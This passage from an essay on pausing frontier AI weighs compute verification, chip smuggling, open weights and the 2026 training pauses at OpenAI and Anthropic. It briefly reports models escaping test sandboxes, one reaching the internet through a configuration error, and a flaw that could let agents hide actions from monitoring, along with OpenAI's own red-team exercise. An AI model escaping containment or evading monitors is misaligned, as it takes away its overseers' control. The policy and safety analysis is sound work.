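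In a reply published two days later, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. If he would, his real objection is that such a pause is infeasible, and better methods of checking compliance could answer it. If he would not, he thinks the benefits of AI outweigh the danger even when no rival can take advantage of a pause, and those methods could not change his mind.

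### Can anyone hide a large training run?

Joy and Kurzweil both expected dangerous technologies to need less and less equipment, but so far the most advanced AI has needed more. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. An H100 chip, made by the American company Nvidia, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so a run of that size would take about 6,000 chips 100 days and draw about 8 megawatts, enough for several thousand homes. Companies have since built sites many times larger. Very large data centres are hard to conceal, unlike a biological weapons laboratory, which can pass for a dairy. Their owners also have to buy chips, and nearly all the best ones come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, which depends on machines that a single Dutch company makes.

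The blog Continuations argues that even a coarse agreement between the United States and China would significantly delay self-improving AI, because such AI depends on massive additions of computing capacity. It answers the objection that the two countries do not trust each other by pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union did not either.

Three developments make hiding easier, and the first is smuggling. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That would be enough for more than twenty simultaneous training runs the size of GPT-4's, though the chips went to many buyers and would be hard to gather in one place unnoticed.

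Training has also become more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI found that improved methods had been halving the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 1,600 in four years. A fixed limit on computation would therefore get weaker each year, as one would expect from Bostrom's completion conjecture. The improvement would presumably slow during a pause, because researchers need a lot of computing power to test which ideas work at large scale.

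A pause on training can't recall an open-weight model that is already on thousands of computers. If the model is dangerous, people can keep using and adapting it with modest equipment. This resembles Kurzweil's point about pathogens and the college laboratory, and the reply is again that restraint has to come before publication. Because open-weight models are so close behind the leading ones, there is little time to keep a new capability out of general reach.

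Researchers have proposed several ways of verifying a halt. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, described one. The chips in a large data centre would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of how it had produced that model, and the inspectors would repeat a few short stretches of the training to check that the record was true. They would also have to track chip sales, so that nobody could run a second, undeclared data centre. The inspectors could do this without understanding the model, because they would only have to establish how much computation went into it.

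Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California have drafted an international agreement that goes much further. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and verify how their owners use them. Its members would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and have it monitored. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, the draft's limit for a single run, but the threshold is low because many small clusters could share the work and the limit has to allow for better methods.

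The draft also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or help people evade the agreement. Inspectors can detect a data centre by its power use and heat, but not two people discussing a better training method at a whiteboard. For that they would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. The agreement would then restrict knowledge, as Joy proposed, and face the same difficulty. A government enforcing it would need more power over scientists than most democracies now have, though it would not need to be a worldwide tyranny. Kurzweil's missing premise therefore has more force against an indefinite halt than against six months without large training runs.

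Other proposals would put inspectors inside the companies. Amodei wants independent evaluators to have the same access as employees, as bank supervisors in some countries do, and Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 without waiting for its rivals. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic and OpenAI have not yet provided all the access they promised, partly because they have secrets to protect, as Joy foresaw. The Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation, doubts that a group of democracies can do this alone and wants the United Nations to start work on verification before the next major advance in AI capability.

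In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous AI behaviour, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that the company had missed. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the repairs. This is a reason to distrust any scheme that depends on a company's own records. It also suggests that a halt would be easier to verify than safe conduct, since an inspector can more easily tell whether chips are training a model than whether the model is secretly misbehaving.

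### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

For three years after the open letter, opponents of a pause could say that no leading company would stop while its competitors went on. In 2026 two leading companies did so, briefly and in part, each pausing a different stage of training. Developers first pretrain a model on enormous amounts of text and other data, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

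| Company and date | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned run | Safety work, which received extra resources | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Tests of its own defences | 11 days, until 1 October |
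| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller research projects | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked it to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, a closed environment for testing software. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason, early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's highest category of cybersecurity danger. The table's August dates come from a later OpenAI post, *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

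The second pause followed another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI spent the pause attacking its own defences, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Its agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company relied on, used them to move between systems, and reached the live internet. OpenAI then patched the software and tightened its network before resuming training. This work is a decent answer to people who asked in 2023 what anyone would do with a pause, though it concerned security, which engineers know how to improve, more than the harder problem of what the models are trying to do.

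Anthropic's delay in training its new model was different because no accident had forced it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). The company is also trying out a rule that bars each new model that advances the frontier from research on more capable successors for 14 days after training. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026), a Japanese report, adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

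Sceptics on social media said that Anthropic had missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as a moral choice. Outsiders can't rule this out. A company also has commercial reasons to stop thieves from copying its most valuable product.

It is hard to say whether rivals gained. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay erases nearly half of its lead, and an 11-day pause erases about an eighth.

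Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. But Google must have trained the first of these before Anthropic's delay began, so the releases aren't evidence that Google benefited from the delay. Any benefit should show up in 2027, when Anthropic's next model arrives later than it otherwise would have.

The pauses also cost the companies less in sales than one might expect, because a company can keep launching products while it stops training. According to the same article, OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, in the middle of its 11-day pause, and Anthropic released two new models on 9 November. Anthropic had told prospective investors in late October that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month, and it still raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November. Stopping for a few weeks was evidently not economic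 suicide. No company has tried stopping for two years while its competitors continued, which would be a much better test of Kurzweil's claim.

Amodei now wants Congress to turn some of this into law. He proposes risk assessments before large training runs, mandatory outside testing, embedded evaluators, and government power to block models that fail safety standards. He would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Such a law would remove much of the objection about domestic rivals because it would bind every American competitor at once, but the objection about foreign rivals would remain.

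Critics who want a halt think this plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI as saying that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. His claim has some support, since even with 90-day waits, companies could in principle go through four generations of models a year, each helping to build the next. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody knows how to determine reliably what a model might do, so dangerous work could pass an official test and be approved. Charlie Bullock, of the policy group LawAI, doubts that Anthropic is sincere, because the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

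In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a stricter bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. In early December 2026, neither their bill nor Amodei's plan was law. The United States and China had agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but not on any limit to training. China's *Global Times*, which Alberto quotes, dismissed Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Anthropic says it will postpone its next model again if its safety and security work is not good enough by January.
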